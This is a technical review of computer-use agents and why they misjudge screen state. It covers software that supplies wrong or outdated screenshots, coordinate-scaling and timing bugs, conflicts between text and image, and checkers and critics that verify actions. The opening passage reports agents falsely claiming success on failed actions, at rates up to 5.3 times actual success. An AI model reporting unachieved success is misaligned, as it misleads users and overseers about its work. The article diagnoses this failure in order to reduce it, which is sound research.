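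An agent that keeps clicking seems to expect that a single click will eventually work. Its mistake is about how the control behaves, since it hasn't assumed that its first click worked. But some agents went on to claim success. When the rules for clicking had changed, they claimed success up to 5.3 times as often as they achieved it, and at that ratio at least four in five claims were false.

These results suggest that agents detect a failed action more readily when the screen stays unchanged than when it shows a false confirmation. Because the studies used different models and tasks, the size of the difference is unknown. A direct test would make the same request fail twice, once with the page unchanged and once with a "Saved" message. An agent that ignores the screen would report success both times, while one that relies on the screen would report success only after the message.

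In *Don't Act Blindly*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran something close to the first half of this test. They paired an unchanged phone screen with a history that recorded the agent's last action as carried out. UI-TARS-7B chose a correct next action 45.5% of the time and repeated the failed one 13.4% of the time. In the remaining cases, it may have relied on the history and moved on to the next step, or detected the failure and chosen the wrong correction.

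## Agent software that supplies a wrong or outdated screen

Researchers programmed BreakingWeb's sites to give agents false reports. An agent's own software can also give the model false information by accident when it takes screenshots or reports the results of actions. The model can then correctly read everything it receives and still be wrong about the state of the interface.

### How researchers collected 335 failures

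Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, studied cases in which the software failed to keep the agent's recorded state consistent with the live state of the interface. The recorded state includes the screenshots, page text, action history and earlier reasoning that the model works from.

The researchers searched the code-sharing site GitHub and chose 40 open-source projects with a working agent and enough evidence to analyse. Of these, 16 operate websites, 17 desktops and 7 phones. The projects had about 2,000 issue reports from users and developers, which the researchers narrowed to 208 candidates using keyword filters, then GPT-4o, then manual review.

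Half of the candidates were closed reports, so the researchers could examine the developers' discussions and fixes. For the open reports, they wrote 62 tasks and ran each one 20 times. They confirmed 99 defects, then looked for the same mistakes in the other projects and counted each successful reproduction as another failure. This brought the total to 335 failures, about 70% of which came from the wider search.

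Three researchers independently sorted the failures into 11 patterns and initially agreed on 95% of the labels. They had helped develop the patterns using the same failures, so outsiders might agree less often. In 119 failures, the software behaved wrongly without crashing or hitting any other error that stopped the run.

### Evidence that did not match the live interface

Shao and colleagues classified each failure by the earliest stage at which the software went wrong. In 88 cases, that stage was capturing the screen and locating things on it. They divided these cases into three subtypes. The failure counts below are calculated from the total of 88 and the published averages per project.

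| Subtype | Projects affected | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Completion or a target accepted without evidence | 13 | 35 |
| Wrong target identified | 15 | 39 |
| Relevant state never exposed | 7 | 14 |

The web agent gemini-browser reported that it had saved a file when it hadn't written one. The phone agent AppAgent tried to tap element 70 on a screen where the software had detected only 66 elements. A simple check would have caught either mistake, but the missing check doesn't explain why the model reported the file as saved. The model may have expected saving to work, as in other false completions, and the software then accepted its claim.

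The cases of wrong targets are also mixed. The web agent LaVague rejected a control because something covered its centre, although other parts of the control were still clickable. In UI-TARS-desktop, the JavaScript code rounded a coordinate of 2.5 to 3 and the Python code rounded it to 2, but a one-pixel difference will rarely make a click miss a button. Another agent, computer_use_ootb, confused taskbar icons with browser launchers, which could be an ordinary misreading of an accurate screenshot.

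Software is most clearly at fault when the model never receives the relevant state. In one case, UI-TARS-desktop had to send a greeting in WhatsApp. It typed the message and clicked where it saw the Send button, but its own transparent status window lay on top and received the click, so the message wasn't sent. The screenshot showed the button but not which window would respond to a click.

Sometimes the software leaves out part of the page. The web agent SeeAct needed a table column called "topics", which it could reach only by scrolling sideways. Its software showed it only the visible part of the table, so the agent concluded there was no match and stopped. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) warns that some dropdown menus don't appear in browser screenshots because the operating system draws them. The model then seems to fail at choosing from a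 menu it can't see.

### A screen that is always 1920 by 1080

The desktop agent Clevrr-Computer has a tool that always reports a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, whatever the real size. Suppose the display is 2560 by 1440, and the Save button is 75% of the way across and 80% of the way down. The model finds the button in the screenshot and uses the reported size to calculate its coordinates:

x = 0.75 × 1920 = 1440

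y = 0.80 × 1080 = 864

The software clicks at (1440, 864) on the real display, but the button is at (0.75 × 2560, 0.80 × 1440), or (1920, 1152). The click lands 480 pixels too far left and 288 pixels too high.

In general, the horizontal error comes from this formula, and the vertical one works the same way:

landing x = correct x × (reported width ÷ real width)

On this display, every click lands at three quarters of the correct distance from the top-left corner. A click meant for a menu at (40, 20) lands at (30, 15) and may still open it, so the agent can appear to work in one part of the screen and aim badly in another. On a smaller display of 1366 by 768, the coordinates (1440, 864) would be off the screen.

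This calculation assumes the model relies on the reported size. A model that gives coordinates in the pixels of a full-size screenshot would still click in the right place.

Software that shrinks screenshots must scale the model's coordinates back up before it clicks. If it reduces a 1920 by 1080 screen to 1280 by 720, it must multiply the coordinates by 1.5. Anthropic notes that its service silently shrinks images that are too large, which can make this conversion wrong. The limit for Claude 4.6 models is 1.15 million pixels, and a 1920 by 1080 screenshot has about 2.07 million. Mac screenshots often have twice as many pixels in each direction as the coordinate system for clicks. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) avoids such mix-ups by converting all positions to one coordinate system before the model receives them.

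### Screenshots taken too early and clicks that arrive too late

Shao and colleagues attribute most timing faults to a later stage, when the software reports the result of an action. The agent software cua reports that a key press has succeeded before the operating system finishes drawing the result, so the next screenshot still shows the old screen. If this happened after a click on Save in the address form, the model would receive a success message and a screenshot taken before the red error line appeared.

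Taking a screenshot can change the screen. In computer_use_ootb, taking a screenshot closed a dropdown menu that the agent had just opened. The agent kept reopening the menu, and each new screenshot closed it again.

Most agent software waits for a fixed time after each action. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, found that this wait ranged from 0 to 10 seconds across OSWorld's official scripts. They ran two models on 100 OSWorld tasks and measured two faults: screenshots taken before the screen was ready, and actions that were valid when the screenshot was taken but not when they were carried out. They then added a small model that watched the screen continuously and decided when the agent should look.

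| Model and method | Early screenshots, share of steps | Outdated actions, share of steps | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash, fixed wait | 9.6% | 17.4% | 66.3% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash, watcher | 2.6% | 8.3% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, fixed wait | 11.4% | 17.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, watcher | 1.9% | 11.8% | 58.7% |

Both faults became much rarer, but the models' task completion rate rose by only about two percentage points, which is similar to the variation between runs. Most of these outdated observations therefore probably did little lasting harm on OSWorld, where the screen mostly stays the same until the agent acts.

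The measure may also count harmless changes. MiMo took about 30 steps per task with the watcher, so 8.3% amounts to more than two outdated actions per task, but the watcher cancelled only 0.03 per task on OSWorld. Either it missed nearly all the outdated actions or most of the changes didn't matter.

Timing matters more when the screen changes on its own. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, record when the interface changes, when the software obtains a new image, when the agent commits to an action and when the application receives it. An agent with the same response time can then fail in four ways:

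- A notification disappears before the software captures it.
- A newer image is available, but the agent acts on an older one.
- The target moves after the agent has committed to a click.
- The click arrives after the deadline.

More frequent screenshots could prevent the first failure, but they wouldn't help with a target that moves after the agent has committed.

In one task, the agent has to click a moving balloon. It chose the right position in the image it received, but the balloon had moved by the time the click arrived, and the click missed by 84 pixels. When the software replaced the old position with the latest one before clicking, Qwen3.8-27B's success rate rose from 0% to 100%. The model took just as long to respond with this fix, so the old position, rather than the delay alone, caused the failures.

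### Outdated page text beside a current screenshot

Some agents receive the page as text as well as a screenshot, and the software may capture the two at different moments. In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues looked for such mismatches on 38 live websites. On pages with tickers, clocks or counters, the text was sometimes out of date within seconds.

In 42 test cases, four open models received outdated text with a current screenshot. They gave the outdated value in 38% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. With screenshots alone, they had correctly answered 94% to 96% of a larger set of questions from the same websites. The software supplied outdated text, but the models also had a correct screenshot and often failed to use it.

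In a separate sample of 120 items where the screenshot and text conflicted, people who received both followed the wrong text only 3% of the time. The evidence provided was therefore usually enough to resolve the conflict.

An agent may not recover from an early error even if later screens are accurate. In short browser tasks, the researchers falsified the page text on the first screen only. When a task needed at least two steps and the agent followed the false text on the first, it recovered at most 3% of the time. Its first click had already changed the page by the time it saw accurate text.

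### Replaying the image the model received

To tell software faults from model faults, a developer can replay the moment the agent went wrong. The developer needs the exact image the model received, after any cropping or shrinking. A 16-pixel checkbox on a 3840 by 2160 display is only about 5 pixels wide in a 1280 by 720 image, so a person checking the original screen may see a tick that the model couldn't. The developer also needs the history, any page text and an independent record of the live state, such as the address stored by the shop.

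The next step is to ask a neutral question about the state, such as "Has the shop saved the new address?", and allow "can't tell" as an answer. A person answers from the image alone, and the model answers twice, once from the image alone and once from the image and the history.

| Person, image only | Model, image only | Model, image and history | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or can't tell | Wrong or can't tell | Wrong | The image was outdated, incomplete or unclear |
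| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The model misread the image or answered from expectation |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The history outweighed the image |
| Right | Right | Right | The fault came later, in planning, aiming or carrying out the action |

A screenshot taken before the red error line appears should produce the first pattern. The person can't detect an error that isn't in the image, and sharper vision wouldn't help the model either. If the error is in the image but unclear, a full-size recording from the same moment should let the person answer.

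The second pattern still has two possible causes. Changing the screen so that the usual answer is wrong, as researchers do with counterfactual images, would help tell them apart.

*D-GARA* (2025) describes a case that would probably produce the third pattern. An app crashed after GPT-4o had typed a search term. The model reopened the app and clicked the search button without retyping the term, although the search box now contained suggested keywords. The researchers attribute the error to the history, which recorded that the model had entered the term. Asking GPT-4o what was in the box, with and without that history, would test their explanation.

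The history can also contain false evidence from the software, such as cua's early success message. If the model answers wrongly only when it has the history, the developer can remove that message, keep the model's own remarks and ask the model again. Answers may vary by chance, so each version needs several runs.

In a related comparison, *ECHOES* (2026) subtracts a model's score when it has only its own written memory from its score when it can see the screens. A large gap shows that the memory has left out information or recorded it wrongly. It does not show which source the model would follow if it had both.

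When the software reports the wrong screen size, the model should still answer all the questions about the page correctly, which is the fourth pattern. Anthropic recommends drawing the model's predicted clicks on the screenshot it received. With Clevrr-Computer, the developer should first convert the coordinates from the reported size to the image's size. If the mark then falls on the Save button but the real click landed elsewhere, the model aimed correctly and the error is in the software.

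### Reported failures and the rate in use

The 335 failures don't show how often software misleads agents in everyday use. People report only some of the faults they encounter, and nobody counted the runs in which the same software worked. The 1,240 runs don't give a rate either, because the researchers designed those tasks to reproduce known problems. They found more than one type of defect in 90% of the projects, but a project can have a defect that few users trigger.

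The selection may also understate timing faults. Shao and colleagues excluded failures that appeared in only a few runs because of an unstable environment. A screenshot taken slightly too early may cause a failure only when a page loads slowly, so some real timing faults could have been mistaken for instability.

In *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), human annotators identified the first decisive error in each of 204 failed OSWorld runs. They attributed 110 failures to reasoning and control, 36 to perception and only 13 to the environment, the tools or the benchmark. Ten of those 13 were benchmark faults, and none were timing or tool failures.

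OSWorld runs on one established set of software, whereas Shao and colleagues searched 40 mostly young projects for software faults. The annotators also relied mainly on screenshots from before and after each action. A screenshot taken too early can look like an accurate record, so they may have blamed the model for some timing faults. To measure how often agent software supplies a wrong or outdated screen in ordinary use, researchers would need to compare saved images with the live state in a random sample of runs, including successful ones.

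## Checking the screen after each action

Even when the screenshot is accurate and current, the model reads it alongside its own earlier words. Once an agent has written "I clicked Save to store the new address", its history contains the expectation that the click would work, mixed in with statements about things that really happened. Checking the screen after each action gives the agent a chance to correct that expectation before later steps build on it.

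### When text and image disagree

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) measured how readily models follow text that contradicts an image. They tested ten models on 5,500 questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and the brands shown on web pages. For the photographs, documents and figures, GPT-4o wrote one correct and one false description per image, each detailed enough to answer the question without the image. Another version of each question came with an unrelated text. The researchers warned the models in the prompt that the text might contain errors.

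The researchers looked only at questions where a model's answer from the text alone differed from its answer from the image alone. They then gave the model both and calculated:

text preference = answers matching the text ÷ (answers matching the text + answers matching the image)

The table shows some of the results for photographs with a false description.

| Model | Accuracy without the text | Accuracy with the false text | Text preference |
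|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.88% | 68.17% | 9.58% |
| GPT-4o | 78.39% | 70.75% | 27.09% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.51% | 50.79% | 29.22% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.82% | 51.55% | 52.42% |
| Claude Haiku | 50.08% | 25.54% | 82.70% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.45% | 28.69% | 85.52% |

Text preference leaves out answers that match neither source. This probably explains how Qwen2-VL-7B could lose 35 points of accuracy with a text preference of only 29%.

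Models favoured the text most when they were confident of the answer from the text and unsure of the answer from the image. That is partly sensible, but it makes an agent more likely to miss a failure when the only evidence is a thin red line in a shrunken screenshot. Phi-3.5, the only model the researchers tested for the effect of order, followed the text more often when the text came before the image. Agent software that puts the history before the screenshot may have the same effect.

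Telling a model what to focus on made little difference. Qwen2-VL-7B's average text preference was 16.8% when prompted to focus on the text and 14.2% when prompted to focus on the image. Training worked much better. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy with false descriptions rose from 28.69% to 71.25%. But its accuracy with correct descriptions fell from 92.32% to 87.56%, so it had also become less likely to use helpful text.

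The brand questions most resemble an agent's work, because the models received a screenshot of a web page together with its HTML code. When the code contained a false brand name, as on some phishing sites, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet followed it less than 1% of the time. Molmo-7B-D followed it 60% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 87.44% to 41.44%.

These models date from 2024, and the false descriptions directly contradict the image. "I clicked Save" doesn't contradict a red error message, because both can be true. The agent makes a mistake only if it infers that the click worked. The 2026 tests in which page text was outdated or a failed action was recorded as carried out are closer to that situation. They show that text can still mislead newer open models, including one trained to operate software.

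### What goes into a step summary

Long histories are expensive, so many agents keep a one-line summary of each step. Im, Jo and colleagues (2025), in *MobiBench*, compared three kinds of history on 508 phone tasks:

- The raw output, which is whatever the agent wrote when it chose the action.
- A summary written before the action takes effect, which describes the expected result.
- A summary written afterwards, when the model can compare the screens before and after the action.

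A summary written before the action is the riskiest, because the model records "saved the new address" in its history whether or not the shop stored it. When the model writes the summary afterwards, the researchers tell it to note whether the action worked as expected and to be critical, since the action or the reason for it might be wrong.

| History | GPT-4.1, tasks completed | GPT-4.1, cost per task | GPT-4.1 mini, tasks completed |
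|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 32.68% | $0.06 | 15.94% |
| Summary written before | 41.93% | $0.12 | 19.69% |
| Summary written after | 42.72% | $0.16 | 24.61% |

GPT-4.1 completed only four more of the 508 tasks when it looked at the resulting screen before writing its summary. But MobiBench can't show how much this check helps when actions fail, because it uses recorded screens, moves to the next screen only after a valid action, and counts the whole task as failed after a single wrong one. A summary that assumes success is therefore always right, as in HalluClear's recordings. The smaller model's five-point gain must have another cause, perhaps that the later summary also records useful details from the new screen.

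*VenusBench-Mobile* (Gong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar prompt in its agent for testing commercial models on phone tasks. The model that writes the summary receives both screenshots, the action, the agent's reason for it and a red dot where the agent tapped. The prompt again tells the model to be critical, but says that for actions that don't change the screen, such as "answer" and "wait", it can "just assume they work as expected".

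This is fairly safe for "answer", which only sends the user a message. It is riskier for "wait", because an agent usually waits for a page to finish loading. If the summary records the wait as successful, the history may imply that the page is ready when it is still loading. It would be safer to record only that the agent waited, and to use the next screenshot to judge whether the page has loaded.

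The prompt for choosing actions tells the agent to examine the current screenshot carefully because the history may be unreliable. This may help, but such instructions had a small effect in the tests by Deng and colleagues, so it probably won't fully offset a false summary.

### A checker that compares two screenshots

Another approach is to make the agent confirm that each action succeeded. *EchoPath* (Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records successful desktop runs and replays them when a similar task comes up. Its planning prompt requires the model to write down, before each action, what must be visible in the next screenshot if the action succeeds.

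A separate model call then checks the step by comparing the screenshots from before and after the action with the expected outcome. It can use other evidence too, such as a record of a completed download. The checker may report success only if the outcome is directly visible or the other evidence proves it. It must not infer success from an icon showing that a program is running, or from an assumption about which window is active. For text edits, it must also look for missing characters and signs of unsaved changes.

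The checker returns one of four verdicts. In the address form, they would work roughly like this:

| Screen after the click on Save | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A message confirms the new address | Succeeded |
| A further dialog opens and asks the user to confirm | Progressed |
| A spinner is turning | Pending |
| A red line marks the missing postcode | Blocked |

A goal checker applies the same standard to the whole task, using the final screenshot. Together, the two checks could catch a visible error message, a click that changed nothing or an unsaved document. They would still accept a false "Saved" message like those in BreakingWeb, because the expected outcome is visible. An outdated screenshot could also lead to a wrong result.

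The checker can miss a failure if the agent words the expected outcome too loosely. If the agent writes "the form closes", the checker will approve a form that closes without storing the address. Giving the checker an expected outcome also means the check resembles a yes-or-no question, which VLMs tend to answer with "yes".

Zhao and colleagues tested EchoPath on 159 desktop tasks for which it already had a successful recording. With GPT-5.5, it completed 145 of them (91.2%) on the second run, using a median of 20,370 tokens and 127.5 seconds. A system that gave the model earlier runs as text completed 91.8%, but used 586,386 tokens and 315.7 seconds. EchoPath used fewer tokens and less time because it replayed stored actions instead of planning them again. The researchers didn't test the checkers separately, so the results don't show how many false completions the checkers prevent or how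 many tokens and how much time the extra model calls add.

### A critic that judges an action in advance

Checking the screen after an action is too late if the agent has already emailed the wrong person. In *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a second model, called a critic, to judge each action before the software carries it out. The critic has eight billion parameters, and they trained it on 52,000 examples based on recorded web, phone and desktop tasks.

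The critic runs twice per step. It first updates a summary of what the agent has achieved, using the previous summary, the last action and the screenshots from before and after it. The agent reads this summary and proposes its next action. The critic then receives the task, the past actions and the current screenshot, with a red X marking the proposed click. It identifies what is under the X, predicts what the click will do and decides whether that serves the task.

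If the verdict is "Good", the software carries out the action. If it is "Bad", the critic outputs one of 12 error types and an explanation of the problem, and the agent revises the action. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Agent | Web | Phone | Windows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B alone | 13.0% | 44.2% | 35.7% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with the critic | 25.3% | 51.5% | 38.0% | 38.3% |
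| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 30.5% | 58.0% | 35.8% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with the critic | 45.5% | 61.6% | 44.2% | 50.4% |

By itself, judging actions in advance raised Gemini 3 Flash's success rate on the web tasks to 35.1%, while the updated summary alone raised it to 42.9%. Most of the gain therefore came from looking back at what had happened. Catching failed actions may account for only part of that, because a short summary of progress also keeps an agent from repeating itself.

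With Qwen3-VL-32B as the agent, the average step took 8.2 seconds without the critic and 17.4 seconds with it. The summary alone raised the time to 11.5 seconds and gave most of the benefit with about a third of the added delay.

Judging in advance can catch a click that would miss the Play button, or typing into an inactive field. It can also stop some false completions, because ending the run is itself an action and the critic's training includes examples of agents that stop too early. But it can't catch a save that the shop is about to reject, because before the click, Save is the right button and the X is in the right place. The failure becomes visible only on the next screen, when the critic updates its summary. Lee and colleagues trained the critic to compare the screenshots from before and after the action to find such silent failures.

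### When the checker has the same expectation

A checker built on the same kind of model as the agent may make the same mistakes. Suppose the agent and the checker each overlook 20% of failed saves. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of failed saves get past both. But if the same screens mislead both models, 20% still get through, and the check uses extra compute without catching any failure the agent missed.

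When Lee and colleagues prompted Qwen3-VL-32B to critique its own actions, without special training, its average success rate rose only from 31.0% to 32.5%. The same critic didn't help Gemini 3 Flash, whose rate went from 41.4% to 41.2%, so using a critic from a different model family was not enough to make it useful.

The trained critic also comes from the Qwen family. It raised the Qwen agent's success rate by 7.3 points (24% of its starting rate) and Gemini's by 9.0 points (22%). A critic can evidently help an agent from its own family. But these are success rates for whole tasks, and they don't measure how often the critic approved the agent's false beliefs.

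The information a critic reads may matter as much as how it was trained. If the agent writes that it will open a certain folder, a critic can approve the plan without checking whether the coordinates fall on that folder. To discourage this, the researchers hid the agent's stated intention in 30% of the training examples for judging actions. Without this step, success on the phone tasks was 47.1% instead of 51.5%, while success on the web tasks stayed the same. The phone benchmark has 138 tasks, so the difference is about six tasks, which is weak evidence on its own.

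Qwen3-VL-32B filtered the artificial errors used to train the critic, and its decisions agreed with the consensus of human reviewers 76.6% of the time. The critic may therefore also have learned some of the filter's mistakes.

Instructions can also cause a model to miss evidence on the screen. In *VenusBench-Mobile*, a VLM judges some tasks by comparing the final screenshot with a reference image, and Gong and colleagues tell it to ignore temporary pop-ups. That is reasonable if the task was only to find a certain page, but when a model checks the address form, a pop-up might be the only sign that the save failed.

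Telling the checker to be stricter can make it flag correct actions as wrong. Im and colleagues had GPT-4.1 review its own actions with an instruction to be "extremely strict", and its success rate fell from 42.72% to 38.19%. Only 53% of the actions it flagged were wrong. After review, the agent corrected 80 wrong actions but replaced 127 correct ones with wrong ones.

False alarms are hard to avoid when most actions work. In an invented example, 950 of 1,000 saves succeed, and a checker detects 80% of the failures but wrongly flags 10% of the successes. It raises 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so about seven in ten warnings are wrong. After a warning, an agent should look for more evidence before repeating the action, because a repeat could place the same order twice.

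A direct test of the objection would use two sets of failed saves, one that the agent had noticed and one that it had reported as successful. The error messages in both sets would be equally easy for people to read. The checker would receive only the screenshots and a neutral question, such as "What does the page show about the address?" If it missed many more failures in the set that the agent had reported as successful, the two models would probably share the expectation. Repeating the test with the agent's history added would show how much of the problem comes from the text.

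A checker doesn't have to be a language model. Before EchoPath replays a recording, it compares a stored picture of a button with every part of the current screen. It accepts a match only if the similarity is at least 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1 and at least 0.02 higher than at the next-best location. This comparison doesn't depend on whether a save usually works, so its errors are independent of a language model's, but they also have to be rare for the check to be useful. In a test with 50 screens from the wrong starting point, mostly from a different application, EchoPath accepted 11.

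### Evidence from outside the picture

Some checks don't use the image. Many programs provide accessibility data, a structured description of the interface for screen readers and similar tools. It can include whether an item is a text field, whether the field is active and what it contains. An agent that can't see whether a search box has a cursor could check this data instead.

TACTILE, the software layer that converts all positions to one coordinate system, uses accessibility data to choose targets and check results. After an action, it checks for changes such as a ticked box, a new value in a field or a closed dialog. If the evidence is weak, it records that instead of treating the action as confirmed. Liu and colleagues found that TACTILE raised the success rate of OpenAI's agent Codex on a set of Mac tasks from 41.1% to 50.0%. The gain was 10.0 percentage points where the programs supplied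 useful accessibility data and 5.6 points where they didn't.

These gains partly reflect better aim, because the agent can activate a button directly instead of clicking at coordinates, so they do not isolate the value of checking. The same is true of *MobiBench*, where GPT-4.1 completed 42.72% of tasks with accessibility data and screenshots but at most 26.97% with images alone.

Accessibility data, file contents and server records each settle a different question, and each has its own gaps.

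| Check | What it can establish | Where it is often unavailable | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility data | Whether a field is active, a box is ticked or a dialog has closed | Drawing areas, remote desktops and controls that consist only of an image | The data may be outdated or mislabelled, or may repeat a false message on the page |
| File contents | Whether a document on disk contains the new text | Online services and apps that keep their files private | The checker may open an old version or a copy in another folder |
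| Server record | Whether the shop has stored the new address | Websites that the agent's developer doesn't run | A delayed update or a stored copy may not match the current record |

Accessibility data describes the interface, so it doesn't help when the interface itself is wrong. If a page displays "Saved" after a failed request, a screen reader will read out the same word. Checking for the file itself doesn't depend on the interface, and would have caught gemini-browser's claim to have saved a file that didn't exist. For an address in an online shop, only the shop's own record can show whether it was saved.

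An agent without access to the server can partly check whether an address was saved by reloading the site and opening the address page again. This usually fetches the stored address instead of repeating what the agent typed. The check fails if the site keeps returning forged information, as it did in BreakingWeb's share-trading run, or if the browser shows a cached copy of the page.

Even with an accurate record, a check finds only the errors that someone thought to look for. The server can confirm that an order exists even when the agent has bought a product very similar to the right one. The check will catch this mistake only if it compares the product in the order with the one the user wanted.

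Writing such checks takes work. Im and colleagues counted 17,458 lines of code behind the checks for the 116 tasks in AndroidWorld, a benchmark that runs agents on live phone apps. That is about 150 lines per task, and whoever writes a check must know how the app stores its data. The effort may be worthwhile for a company that updates thousands of addresses through the same form, but it rarely is for a single request on an unfamiliar website.
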